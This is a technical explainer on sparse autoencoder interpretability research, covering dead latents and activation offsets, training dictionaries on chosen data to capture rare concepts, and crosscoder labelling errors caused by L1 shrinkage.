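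A common choice for α is 1/32. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limit the number of dead latents in $\hat{e}$ to half the length of the activation vector and weaken the extra term when fewer than that are dead. Unlike ghost gradients, this method keeps ReLU, so a dead latent with a negative sum still gets no gradient, and the third latent in the toy example would remain stuck.

Imposing sparsity gradually can also help. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B and noticed that some latents did not fire until halfway through training if *k* was fixed from the start. They therefore lowered *k* from the length of the activation vector to its final value over the first 10% of training. With this schedule and the transpose start, dead latents were rarely a problem, so the researchers did not use an auxiliary loss.

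### How many latents the remedies save

In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when nothing was done to prevent it. With transpose initialization and the auxiliary loss, only 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations.

More recent experiments show a similar effect in smaller dictionaries. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) found that without the auxiliary loss, 54 to 69% of latents were dead in SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, depending on the layer, and 61 to 83% on Qwen3 8B. With the auxiliary loss, almost none were dead. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), no SAE had more than 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint.

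Two dictionaries with the same number of live latents can differ in quality. *Size Doesn't Matter* compares ordinary encoders with encoders that score activations by cosine similarity, which ignores the activations' length. With the auxiliary loss, more than 99% of latents were alive in both kinds of SAE, and the reconstructions were almost equally good. The cosine version still scored 14.6% higher on a test of how well a few latents could predict labelled properties.

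### Latents that are dead before training begins

Simon and colleagues asked why the same SAE design had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. They traced much of the difference to a constant offset in the activations, which determines before training begins whether many of the latents will die.

Suppose one entry of the activation vector is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent whose random starting weight on that entry is 0.01 gets +10 from it on every input, which far outweighs the contribution of the other entries, so the latent always fires. If the weight is −0.01, the latent gets −10 and never fires. Only latents with a weight close to zero on that entry can respond to differences between inputs.

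In general, if μ is the average activation vector, a latent's starting sum splits into two parts:

$$w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The first part is a fixed shift and the second varies with the input. Simon and colleagues measure their relative size with

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry. Before calculating γ on real models, they rescale every activation vector to the same length, so that a few unusually long vectors do not inflate σ.

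Random encoder weights of length 1 in a space of $d$ dimensions give shifts that follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The varying part has a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Over $N$ test inputs, its largest value is about $C$ standard deviations above zero, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is 4.26. A latent whose shift is more negative than $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ never gets above zero. The share of such latents is

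$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

The number of dimensions cancels out. In a TopK SAE with $n$ latents, the latent must also rank among the *k* largest. When γ is large, the same latents win on almost every input, so the bar is roughly the *k*th largest shift. This gives

$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

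For example, when γ = 15, *k* = 64 and *n* = 8,192, *C*/γ is 0.284 and $t_k$ is 2.42. The first formula gives Φ(−0.284), so about 39% of latents can never get above zero. The second gives Φ(2.13), so about 98%, including that 39%, never reach the top 64. Only about 135 of the 8,192 latents would ever fire. AlphaFold3 and an early layer of ESM3, another protein model, both have a γ of about 15, and their SAEs did start with about 98% of latents dead.

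Simon and colleagues then tested the formulas, without fitting them to the data, on 454 combinations of model and layer from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between γ and the starting share of dead latents was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The ReLU formula predicted somewhat too many deaths in layers with occasional extreme activations, because these can lift a latent above zero when activations that followed a bell curve would not.

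### Why training revives some latents and not others

These correlations were measured in SAEs before training, and some of the dead latents recover during training. Simon and colleagues tracked this recovery on artificial activations with γ = 20. The activations of live latents fell, so latents that had only missed the TopK cutoff recovered within about 200,000 steps. Latents whose sums were negative on every input recovered much more slowly.

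Their SAEs subtract a learned bias vector from each activation before encoding and add it back after decoding. Once the bias equals μ, the harmful shift is gone. But the live latents learn to reproduce the offset first, which removes most of the error that would have moved the bias toward μ. After 2 million steps, the bias had moved about 90% of the way to μ at γ = 20, but only 50 to 70% at γ of 30 or more, where 75 to 90% of latents were still dead. When the researchers froze the bias, the latents with negative sums never recovered.

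The auxiliary loss did not speed up the bias. It mainly saved latents that would otherwise have dropped below zero when the live latents lowered their activations. This helped a lot when γ was between 10 and 20, but much less at 30 and above, where most of the negative sums had been negative from the start. Ghost gradients did not fix the offset problem either, and Simon and colleagues suspect that the exponential is too small when a sum is far below zero.

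### Subtracting the mean

The direct solution is to set the bias to the centre of the activations before training. In one layer of ESM3, this reduced the starting share of dead latents from 83% to nearly zero, without an auxiliary loss. Bricken et al. and Gao et al. had already centred their activations but had not explained when this was necessary.

The choice of centre affects how many latents are dead at the start. In four of the 19 models, a few tokens with enormous activations pull the mean away from typical tokens. In one layer of ModernBERT, a language model, Simon and colleagues found that 55% of latents were dead at the start without centring, 89% when they subtracted the mean, and none when they subtracted the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations.

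In Evo1, a genome model, 73% of latents were still dead at the start of training even after centring. Nearly all the variation in its activations lies along 4 of 4,096 directions, so TopK always selects the latents that happen to align with them. Rescaling the activations to vary equally in all directions eliminated these dead latents too.

An offset is unlikely to be the main cause of dead latents in most language models. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with no dead latents on every language model in their main comparison. The high shares of dead latents for Gemma and Qwen in *Size Doesn't Matter* come from runs of only 50 million tokens, so some latents may not have had time to recover. Sparsity pressure can also kill latents later in training. One L1 SAE that Simon and colleagues trained on an image model began with no latents dead from the offset and ended with about 80% dead under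 a strong penalty. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries also used an L1 penalty, but it is unknown whether sparsity, an offset or something else killed their latents.

### What dead latents cost in concepts

Simon and colleagues tested whether live latents were useful by training SAEs of three sizes on ESM3 and looking for 187 biological concepts from a protein database. They counted a concept as found if at least one latent detected it with an F1 above 0.7.

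| Latents | Concepts found without centring | Concepts found with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The centred SAE with 2,048 latents found more concepts than the uncentred one with 8,192. Quadrupling the dictionary added 27 concepts with centring and 12 without it.

In another run on the same layer, about 75% of the latents in an ordinary SAE with 8,192 latents were dead. If a similar share were dead here, the ordinary SAE had about as many live latents as the centred SAE with 2,048 latents, yet it found 27 fewer concepts. Some of its live latents were probably of little use too, since an offset also produces latents that fire on almost every input.

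This is good evidence that dead latents cost a dictionary concepts, but weak evidence about rare ones. Simon and colleagues chose the 187 concepts from a list of 833 because SAEs on an older protein model had already detected them at least moderately well. This probably removed many of the concepts that are hardest to detect, and the results do not show how often each of the 187 occurs.

### Is a dead latent just a rare one?

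Even a perfect latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has about a 99% chance ($e^{-0.01}$) of not activating over 10 million tokens and so being counted as dead. The chance is higher if the concept's occurrences cluster in a few documents.

Studies also use different cut-offs for calling a latent "dead". The table shows how rare a concept must be before a latent that detects it perfectly has a 50% chance of being counted as dead, assuming the concept's occurrences are scattered through the data.

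| Test | Sample | Concept frequency at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues, after training | 100,000 inputs | 1 in 140,000 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 1 million inputs | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Gao and colleagues | 10 million tokens | 1 in 14 million |
| Bricken and colleagues, for resampling | 102 million activations | 1 in 150 million |

This matters during training because the remedies act on any latent classified as dead. Resampling overwrites a latent completely. Bricken and colleagues reduced this risk by checking for activity over a long period and by stopping resampling after a tenth of the training run, so it could not overwrite rare latents that formed later. The auxiliary loss changes latents more gently, but it can act throughout training. If a perfect latent for a once-in-a-billion concept had encoder sums large enough for the auxiliary loss to select it, training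 could pull it towards unrelated errors. None of these studies measured whether this happens.

A very low share of dead latents can therefore be a sign that a dictionary contains almost no latents for extremely rare concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, no SAE had more than 3 latents that appeared dead over 10 million activations. If one of those SAEs had 100 perfect latents for once-in-a-billion concepts, about 99 of them would have appeared dead over that sample.

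### Evidence from latents that almost never fire

Most of the evidence suggests that latents that almost never fire are failures of training. Bricken and colleagues plotted how often the latents in their SAEs fired and often saw two groups. In one SAE, latents in the first group fired on roughly one token in 100,000, and almost all of them were interpretable. Those in the second group fired on roughly one token in 10 million, and almost none were interpretable. More of the second group died when training ran longer. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the second group was probably an artefact of training, although they describe their judgement of its interpretability as anecdotal.

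In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda described a similar group in an SAE on a different one-layer model. None of its latents were dead, but more than half fired on less than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these had nearly the same encoder weights, and 95% of them fired together on one input. The same direction appeared with other random seeds, so Nanda thought it reflected something real in the model, though he could not interpret it. Whichever view is right, thousands of latents with nearly the same encoder weights cannot be tracking thousands of different rare concepts.

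Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide a clearer case because they know every feature in their artificial data. At low L0, their BatchTopK SAEs had some dead latents, and their Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries, had many more. These latents fired occasionally, but far less often than once per test window. The rarest feature in the benchmark occurs about once in 2,000 samples, so a latent tracking it would fire about 500 times in the million-sample test. The dead latents were therefore not tracking rare features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think these latents were stuck at settings that no small change could improve.

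The standard auxiliary loss did not prevent this. It trains every dead latent on the full dictionary's error, but a latent in a smaller nested dictionary should help reduce that dictionary's error, which is much larger. A version that used each nested dictionary's own error produced better SAEs with fewer dead latents, but some remained.

Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. In this benchmark, they never had dead latents and had the best reconstruction, but their latents matched the true features poorly.

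Some latents that rarely fire are clearly useful. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes one that responds to a raised hemidiaphragm (half of the muscle beneath the lungs). It fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples, but its description predicted its firing with an F1 of 0.97. The study found no correlation between how often latents fired and how interpretable they were. But this latent fires about once in 3,000 samples, so we can't infer from it whether latents that fire once in 10 million are useful.

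The artificial data also can't show whether the dead latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries are stuck or represent extremely rare concepts, because real text does contain such concepts. A longer sample would help, but even a perfect latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about 3 billion tokens for a 95% chance of firing at least once. It would take less compute to guess a latent's concept from its direction and run the latent on text that mentions that concept often, where a working latent should fire many times and a stuck one not at all.

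### How far live latents extend a dictionary's reach

By the Sonnet rule, the threshold frequency is about one over the number of live latents. If every latent in the largest Sonnet dictionary had been alive, the threshold would have fallen from about 1 in 12 million tokens to about 1 in 34 million, and a once-in-a-billion concept would still have been about 30 times too rare.

Reviving all the dead latents in a dictionary where a share *s* is dead multiplies the number of live latents by 1/(1−*s*), which is a factor of 10 when 90% are dead but only 1.08 when 7% are. The gain in rare concepts is at best this large, because that would require the revived latents to find new concepts as efficiently as the others did.

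Having fewer dead latents can still save a great deal of computing power. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE had about 15 million live latents, while the Sonnet dictionary had about 12 million, despite having twice as many latents in total. The two dictionaries were trained on different models, so these counts do not show which one covers more concepts.

Rarity also limits how much a latent can learn, even if it stays alive. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens, in which a once-in-a-billion concept would occur about 40 times. For GPT-4, they found that the number of tokens needed for the loss to settle grew more slowly than the dictionary, roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. If *k* stays the same and training follows this trend, the average latent in a dictionary 16 times larger fires only about 38% as many times during training. Gao and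 colleagues point out that the trend must break eventually, since the number of examples per latent would otherwise approach zero.

The auxiliary loss does not remove the bias towards common features, because it is also averaged over many tokens. A revived latent lowers this loss most by fixing a large, frequent error. If common features still lack good latents, revived latents will probably represent those features first.

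### Do revived latents find rare features?

The closest evidence comes from artificial data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. It sorted the features into fifths by frequency and counted a feature as recovered if a latent matched it with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Resampling and auxiliary losses helped ordinary SAEs recover substantially more features, including rare ones. The paper's new training method recovered more features in every fifth.

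This suggests that dead latents can keep rare features out of a dictionary that has room for them. However, the comparison by frequency used a single random seed, and the dictionary had as many latents as there were features. Real dictionaries probably have far fewer latents than features, so revived latents could match more common features instead of rare ones. The experiment also estimated frequencies from 500,000 examples, too few to measure the frequency of a one-in-a-million feature. And a higher score for the whole SAE does not show that the revived latents were the ones that matched the rare features.

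Another approach is to help latents before they die. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) adds a loss for latents that are alive but underused. The loss could rescue a latent that is becoming stuck. But a latent that correctly tracks a rare concept may also look underused, and the loss could push it to fire on something else.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether revived latents in a language model capture rare concepts. Researchers could train two dictionaries of the same size on the same text, one with an auxiliary loss and one without, and search both for concepts of known frequency, as Templeton and colleagues did for Sonnet. Recording which latents died and recovered during training would show whether any rare concepts gained were captured by those latents or by ones that never died.

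## Can better-chosen data replace a larger dictionary?

Within a chosen domain, better-chosen data can often replace a larger dictionary. Reviving every dead latent in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would have let it reach concepts about three times rarer, but training on text about a subject can make a concept a thousand times more frequent. Researchers have used such text to obtain latents for refusal and for medical and chemical terms. However, they have to know the subject in advance, and none of these experiments measured how far the frequency threshold for recovering a concept moves.

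### The frequency a researcher can change

Researchers can train the dictionary on any mixture of text, because they only run that text through the finished model to collect activations. Changing how often a concept appeared in the model's own training text would require training a new model, which might have different features.

Suppose medical text makes up a thousandth of a general collection, and a concept occurs once in 10,000 tokens of medical text and nowhere else. The concept then occurs once in 10 million tokens of the whole collection. The table applies the Sonnet rule that the threshold frequency is about one over the number of alive latents.

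| Dictionary's training text | Concept frequency | Alive latents for even odds | Tokens for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 10 billion |
| 90% general, 10% medical | About 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Medical text only | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 million |

The mixture seems worthwhile because it makes the concept a hundred times more frequent and concepts outside medicine only about 10% rarer.

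These figures may be too optimistic, because all the other medical concepts also become more frequent. If 100 features are active on a typical token, up to a million features could each occur once in 10,000 tokens, far more than 10,000 latents can represent. The rule also comes from dictionaries trained on text that closely resembled Sonnet's own training data, so it may partly reflect how well Sonnet had learned each concept.

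### Selecting text about a rare subject

*Decoding Dark Matter* introduced specialised SAEs for rare concepts in 2024. The method starts with a small sample of text on a subject, called the seed, and searches a large collection for related passages. In the physics experiment, the researchers used a seed of 9,200 tokens from physics papers to select 13.9 million tokens of web text. They then fine-tuned a general SAE with 16,384 latents on that text.

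The researchers compared several ways of choosing passages. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the seed, giving rare words more weight. Dense retrieval uses an embedding model to find passages with similar meanings. TracIn ranks passages higher if training on them would change the SAE's weights in the same direction as training on the seed. Because TracIn takes a lot of compute, the researchers applied it only after BM25 or dense retrieval had narrowed the collection to 1% of its original size.

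Each SAE was tested by replacing the activations of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how well the model still predicted physics text. Fine-tuning on data chosen by any of the selection methods worked better than fine-tuning on the whole web collection. Dense retrieval beat BM25, and TracIn improved the results slightly further. BM25 did much worse on physics instructions written in a different style from the papers. Repeated training on the seed improved results on the papers but hurt them on the instructions, so a specialised SAE can learn the style of its sample as well as the subject.

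### Giving more weight to large errors

Even in specialised text, an average loss favours the most common concepts. *Decoding Dark Matter* therefore also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to examples with high loss:

$$\tilde L_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{tL_i}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the ordinary SAE loss on example $i$ in a batch of $n$, and $t$ is the tilt. The tilted loss is close to the average loss when $t$ is near zero, and close to the largest single loss when $t$ is very large. For losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2 and the tilted loss at $t=1$ is 3.67. The fourth example has 95% of the influence on training under the tilted loss, compared with 25% under the average.

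Tilting shifted the specialised SAEs' coverage towards rarer physics tokens. However, the comparison scaled each SAE's total coverage to the same value, so it does not show that more rare tokens had latents. A language model's descriptions also predicted the firing of tilted latents better than that of untilted ones. But the tilted latents fired more broadly, and the researchers describe the method as trading precision for recall.

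Training with a tilted loss still requires choosing the text carefully. In batches of 4,096 tokens, a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens appears in only about one batch in 2,400, and tilting cannot help when the concept is absent. If better-chosen text raised its frequency to once in 10,000 tokens, the concept would appear in about a third of the batches. The tilted loss can also give extra weight to garbled text and other oddities that the SAE reconstructs badly.

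### A small specialised dictionary against a larger general one

*Decoding Dark Matter* also tested specialised SAEs on removing gender bias from a classifier. The SAEs were fine-tuned on 8 million tokens, which dense retrieval had selected using just five biographies. The researchers trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They then switched off the SAE latents that contributed most to this reliance.

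The table gives the accuracy for the worst-performing of the four combinations of gender and profession. The original classifier scored 24.4%. The last column gives the accuracy after the researchers switched off the latents and retrained the classifier.

| SAEs | Latents in each | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 32,768 | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 32,768 | 88.5% | 89.5% |
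| General, cut down | 4,096 | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut down | 4,096 | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The small specialised SAEs roughly matched general ones eight times their size. This is direct evidence that better-chosen data can replace latents on a narrow task. The small general SAEs are a poor baseline because they are just the first 4,096 latents of the large ones, with no further training. For the full-size SAEs, retraining the classifier removed almost all the advantage.

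The task provides little evidence about rare concepts, since neither gender nor these professions are rare in ordinary text. The researchers also chose which latents to switch off using labelled examples of all four groups, which someone looking for an unknown bias would not have.

### Adding a subject without losing the rest

Anthropic tested rarity more closely. Its largest Sonnet dictionary, with 34 million latents, had few specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones concerned dangerous or illegal items more broadly, such as bombs and recreational drugs. After researchers added synthetic text about biological weapons to the dictionary's training mixture, the most useful latent for recognising harmful biology prompts responded to discussions of modifying pathogens. The researchers present this result as preliminary and don't report how many new latents appeared, but it shows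 that adding relevant data can provide detail that the large dictionary lacked.

*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) leaves the general SAE unchanged and trains a second, smaller SAE on the general one's errors in a new domain. If the general SAE reconstructs *x* as $\hat{x}$, the second learns to reconstruct $x-\hat{x}$, and the two outputs are added together to give the final reconstruction. The second SAE had 1,024 latents, with about five active at a time, and was trained on a billion tokens per domain.

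The table shows explained variance for SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B. On general text, the original SAE scored 0.719.

| Domain | Original SAE | With second SAE | Original SAE after fine-tuning | Fine-tuned SAE on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.837 | 0.448 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.829 | 0.517 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.850 | 0.515 |

Fine-tuning the whole SAE gave the best results within each domain but made it perform much worse elsewhere. Adding a second SAE left the general score at 0.717 or higher, and adding all three such SAEs at once left it above 0.71.

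Training on the SAE's errors may not be essential. Koriagin and colleagues also added 1,024 latents to the original dictionary and trained only those, and the scores were similar, with slightly more latents active. Most of the benefit seems to come from freezing the old latents and choosing the new text. Explained variance does not measure whether rare concepts gained latents, but several of the new chemistry latents had no close equivalent in the general SAE.

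Another option is to train a dictionary from scratch on one domain. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs, and less of their remaining error was linearly predictable from the activations, which suggests that they missed fewer features. One medical latent responded to infectious mononucleosis, whereas several of the Gemma Scope latents the paper lists for comparison responded to common words such as "often" and "get".

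The medical SAEs differed from Gemma Scope in both subject matter and training recipe. Comparing them with a web-text SAE trained using the medical SAEs' recipe would have isolated the effect of the data. About 94% of the medical examples came from a single collection of entrance-exam questions, so it is unclear how well the latents would work on hospital notes or research papers.

### Web text and refusal

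Research on refusal provides a more controlled comparison. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One used the Pile, a large general collection that includes web text, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They kept the other training settings identical and put the Pile text into the model's chat format.

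The refusal direction was the model's average activation at the end of harmful requests minus its average at the end of harmless ones. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to reconstruct this direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE, which fired at the end of harmful requests. The closest latent in the Pile SAE fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and seemed to represent mentions of harm in general.

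Removing the chat latent's direction from the activations reduced refusals more than removing the Pile latent's direction, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too rare in the Pile for a dictionary of this size to include a latent for them. This explanation fits the frequency rule, but they did not count such requests or test wider dictionaries. They also trained only one SAE on each collection for this model, so some of the difference could come from the random seed.

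Training on better-chosen data helped only partly on a related task, detecting harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B. Some of these requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that fine-tuning Gemma Scope SAEs on chat text improved classifiers built on SAE latents about as much as training new SAEs on that text. But fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap to an ordinary linear classifier trained on the model's activations.

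Smith and colleagues then added the classifier's own training prompts to the fine-tuning text, sometimes many times over, and saw no significant improvement. If rarity had been the only obstacle, this should have helped. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single feature. In that case, a linear classifier could still combine many features, but no single latent could match the concept.

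### What specialised text costs

The main drawback is that someone has to choose the subject. A researcher who suspects that a model has learned about a particular poison can collect text about it, but one who wants to find out what a model has learned may not know which text to collect.

Selecting unusual activations automatically might avoid this problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with repeatedly picking the activation farthest from those already chosen. Picking distant activations gave latents with better automated descriptions in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. It also favoured long activation vectors, averaging 19 to 29% above normal length in Gemma 2 2B. Long vectors need not represent rare concepts, and the study did not test whether any rare concepts gained latents.

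Small domains may also contain too little text to train an SAE well. When Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on random samples of web text, 5 million tokens gave a reconstruction fairly close to that of an SAE trained on 500 million. But only 2% of the smaller run's latents closely matched one in the larger run, and at 50 million tokens the share was still only 29%. A specialised SAE trained from scratch on a few million tokens could reconstruct text well even though most of its latents were unreliable. The second SAEs of Koriagin and colleagues needed about 200 million tokens before they stopped interfering with general text, and many rare subjects have far less text than that.

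A latent's precision can also fall sharply outside the domain if its concept is rarer there. With the same recall and false-positive rate, a latent with 86% precision where its concept occurs once in 10,000 tokens would have only 0.6% precision where the concept occurs once in 10 million. The latent may still be useful for studying the model, but almost all of its activations on general text would be false positives.

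The most serious problem for interpretation is that a latent may reflect the chosen text more than anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For larger models, automated descriptions of these latents scored about as well as descriptions of latents from trained models. The latents in the random models tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, which suggests that they mostly reflected the words in the text. A dictionary trained on medical text could therefore probably have a latent for "mononucleosis" even if the model knew nothing about the disease. The chat latent's effect on refusals is much better evidence that the model uses that latent's direction.

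Training on text unlike the model's training data can also make latents less reproducible. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia 2.8B, a model without instruction training. About 13% of latents matched between two random seeds when the SAEs were trained on FLAN, a collection of written instructions, compared with 29% when they were trained on text the model had generated. However, the Pile gave slightly more reproducible latents than self-generated text in all five models tested on it. Self-generated text is also a poor way to find rare concepts unless researchers prompt the model to write about them, because unprompted text should contain them about as rarely as the model's training text did.

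### Separating the model's data from the dictionary's

Kissane and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of an SAE's training text from the effect of the model by also training SAEs on the base version of their Qwen model, before chat training. The base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. For this task, the SAE's training text mattered more than which version of the model supplied the activations. But the experiment did not control how often either model had seen harmful requests, and conversations differ from Pile text in many other ways.

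A cleaner experiment would independently choose how often each concept appears in the model's training text and in the dictionary's. Researchers could invent 90 animals and write many passages about each. In the model's training text, 30 animals would each appear once in 100,000 tokens, 30 once in a million, and 30 once in 10 million. The dictionary's training text would use the same three frequencies, but with the animals reassigned so that each of the nine combinations of frequencies had ten animals. The rest of both texts would be ordinary web text.

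The researchers would then train dictionaries of several sizes, each with several random seeds, and look for a latent for each animal. The test passages would mention every animal equally often, so that an animal's frequency in the test text did not affect its score. The researchers would also train a linear classifier on labeled examples to check whether the model represented each animal at all in the chosen layer.

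If an animal's frequency in the dictionary's training text determines whether it passes the threshold for getting a latent, animals that are equally frequent in that text should be equally likely to have latents, however rare they were in the model's training data. If rare concepts are missing mainly because the model represents them poorly, recovery should depend on their frequency in the model's training data, and adding text about them to the dictionary's training mixture would help little. Both could matter. For example, the model might need a minimum number of examples to learn an animal, with only the dictionary's training text mattering beyond that point.

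An invented name is a distinctive string of tokens, so a dictionary might learn a latent for it even if the model had learned nothing about the animal. Repeating the experiment on a copy of the model with random weights would show how often that happens. Some test passages should also describe the animals without naming them, since a latent that responds only to the name would not fire on those passages.

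## Why do crosscoders mark shared concepts as exclusive to one model?

Crosscoders trained with an L1 penalty often mark shared concepts as exclusive to one model. The penalty can shrink one model's direction for a concept to zero even when that model has the concept. The penalty can also be no higher for two separate latents, one per model, than for one shared latent, so the crosscoder may learn the separate ones. When researchers compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat-tuned version, about two-thirds of the latents marked exclusive to the chat model were mislabeled. Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK removed nearly all of these errors. Researchers use the labels to work out what a model learned in fine-tuning, and thousands of false differences make the real ones hard to find.

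### How a crosscoder handles two models

Let $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$ be the two models' activation vectors for the same token at the same layer. The encoder has a separate list of weights for each model, but it adds the results together to give each latent a single activation:

$$f_j = \max\!\left(0,\; e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

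The decoder uses this activation twice, with a different direction for each model:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = c^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = c^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Lindsey and colleagues trained their crosscoders with an L1 penalty. With λ as the weight of the penalty, the loss is

$$\lVert h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

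A BatchTopK crosscoder has no such penalty. It multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of the lengths of its two directions, ranks the products across the batch and keeps the largest. A longer direction makes a latent more likely to be kept but does not add to the loss.

### Labelling latents by length

Lindsey and colleagues labelled a latent exclusive to one model when its direction in the other had near-zero length, because a latent has nothing to reconstruct in a model that lacks the concept. They trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared.

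Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. A few made sense, such as some base-model latents that represented conversations at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) also found that exclusive latents tended to fire often and to mix several meanings.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, investigated whether such labels were correct. They used this version of the relative decoder norm:

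$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

The score is 1 if the base direction has zero length, 0 if the chat direction does, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, base-only if it scores at most 0.1, and shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

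Jiralerspong and Bricken instead divide one direction's length by the sum of both lengths. A latent right at the 0.9 cut-off scores 0.83 on their scale, so cut-offs from different papers are not interchangeable. They also report that lengths are almost never exactly zero in a standard BatchTopK crosscoder. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, the median latent among the 500 most skewed towards Llama still had a Qwen direction about 13% as long as its Llama direction, and among the 500 most skewed towards Qwen, the Llama direction was about 21% as long as the Qwen direction.

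The length of a latent's weights is an indirect measure of what the latent does. In crosscoders that cover several layers of one model, *fmxcoders* (2026) found that latents depended on an average of only about two layers, even though the lengths of their weights were spread evenly across the layers.

### Complete shrinkage

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can produce a false label. They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent fires with activation $f$, and the base direction that would give the best reconstruction has length $r$. If the crosscoder uses a direction of length $s$ instead, the part of the loss that depends on $s$ is

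$$f^2(r-s)^2+\lambda f s$$

This is lowest at

$$s=\max\!\left(0,\; r-\frac{\lambda}{2f}\right)$$

Every direction is therefore shortened by the same amount, λ/(2*f*), and any direction shorter than that becomes zero. With *f* = 2 and λ = 1, the amount is 0.25, so a chat direction that should have length 1 ends up at 0.75, and a base direction that should have length 0.24 ends up at zero. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept at about a quarter of the chat model's strength.

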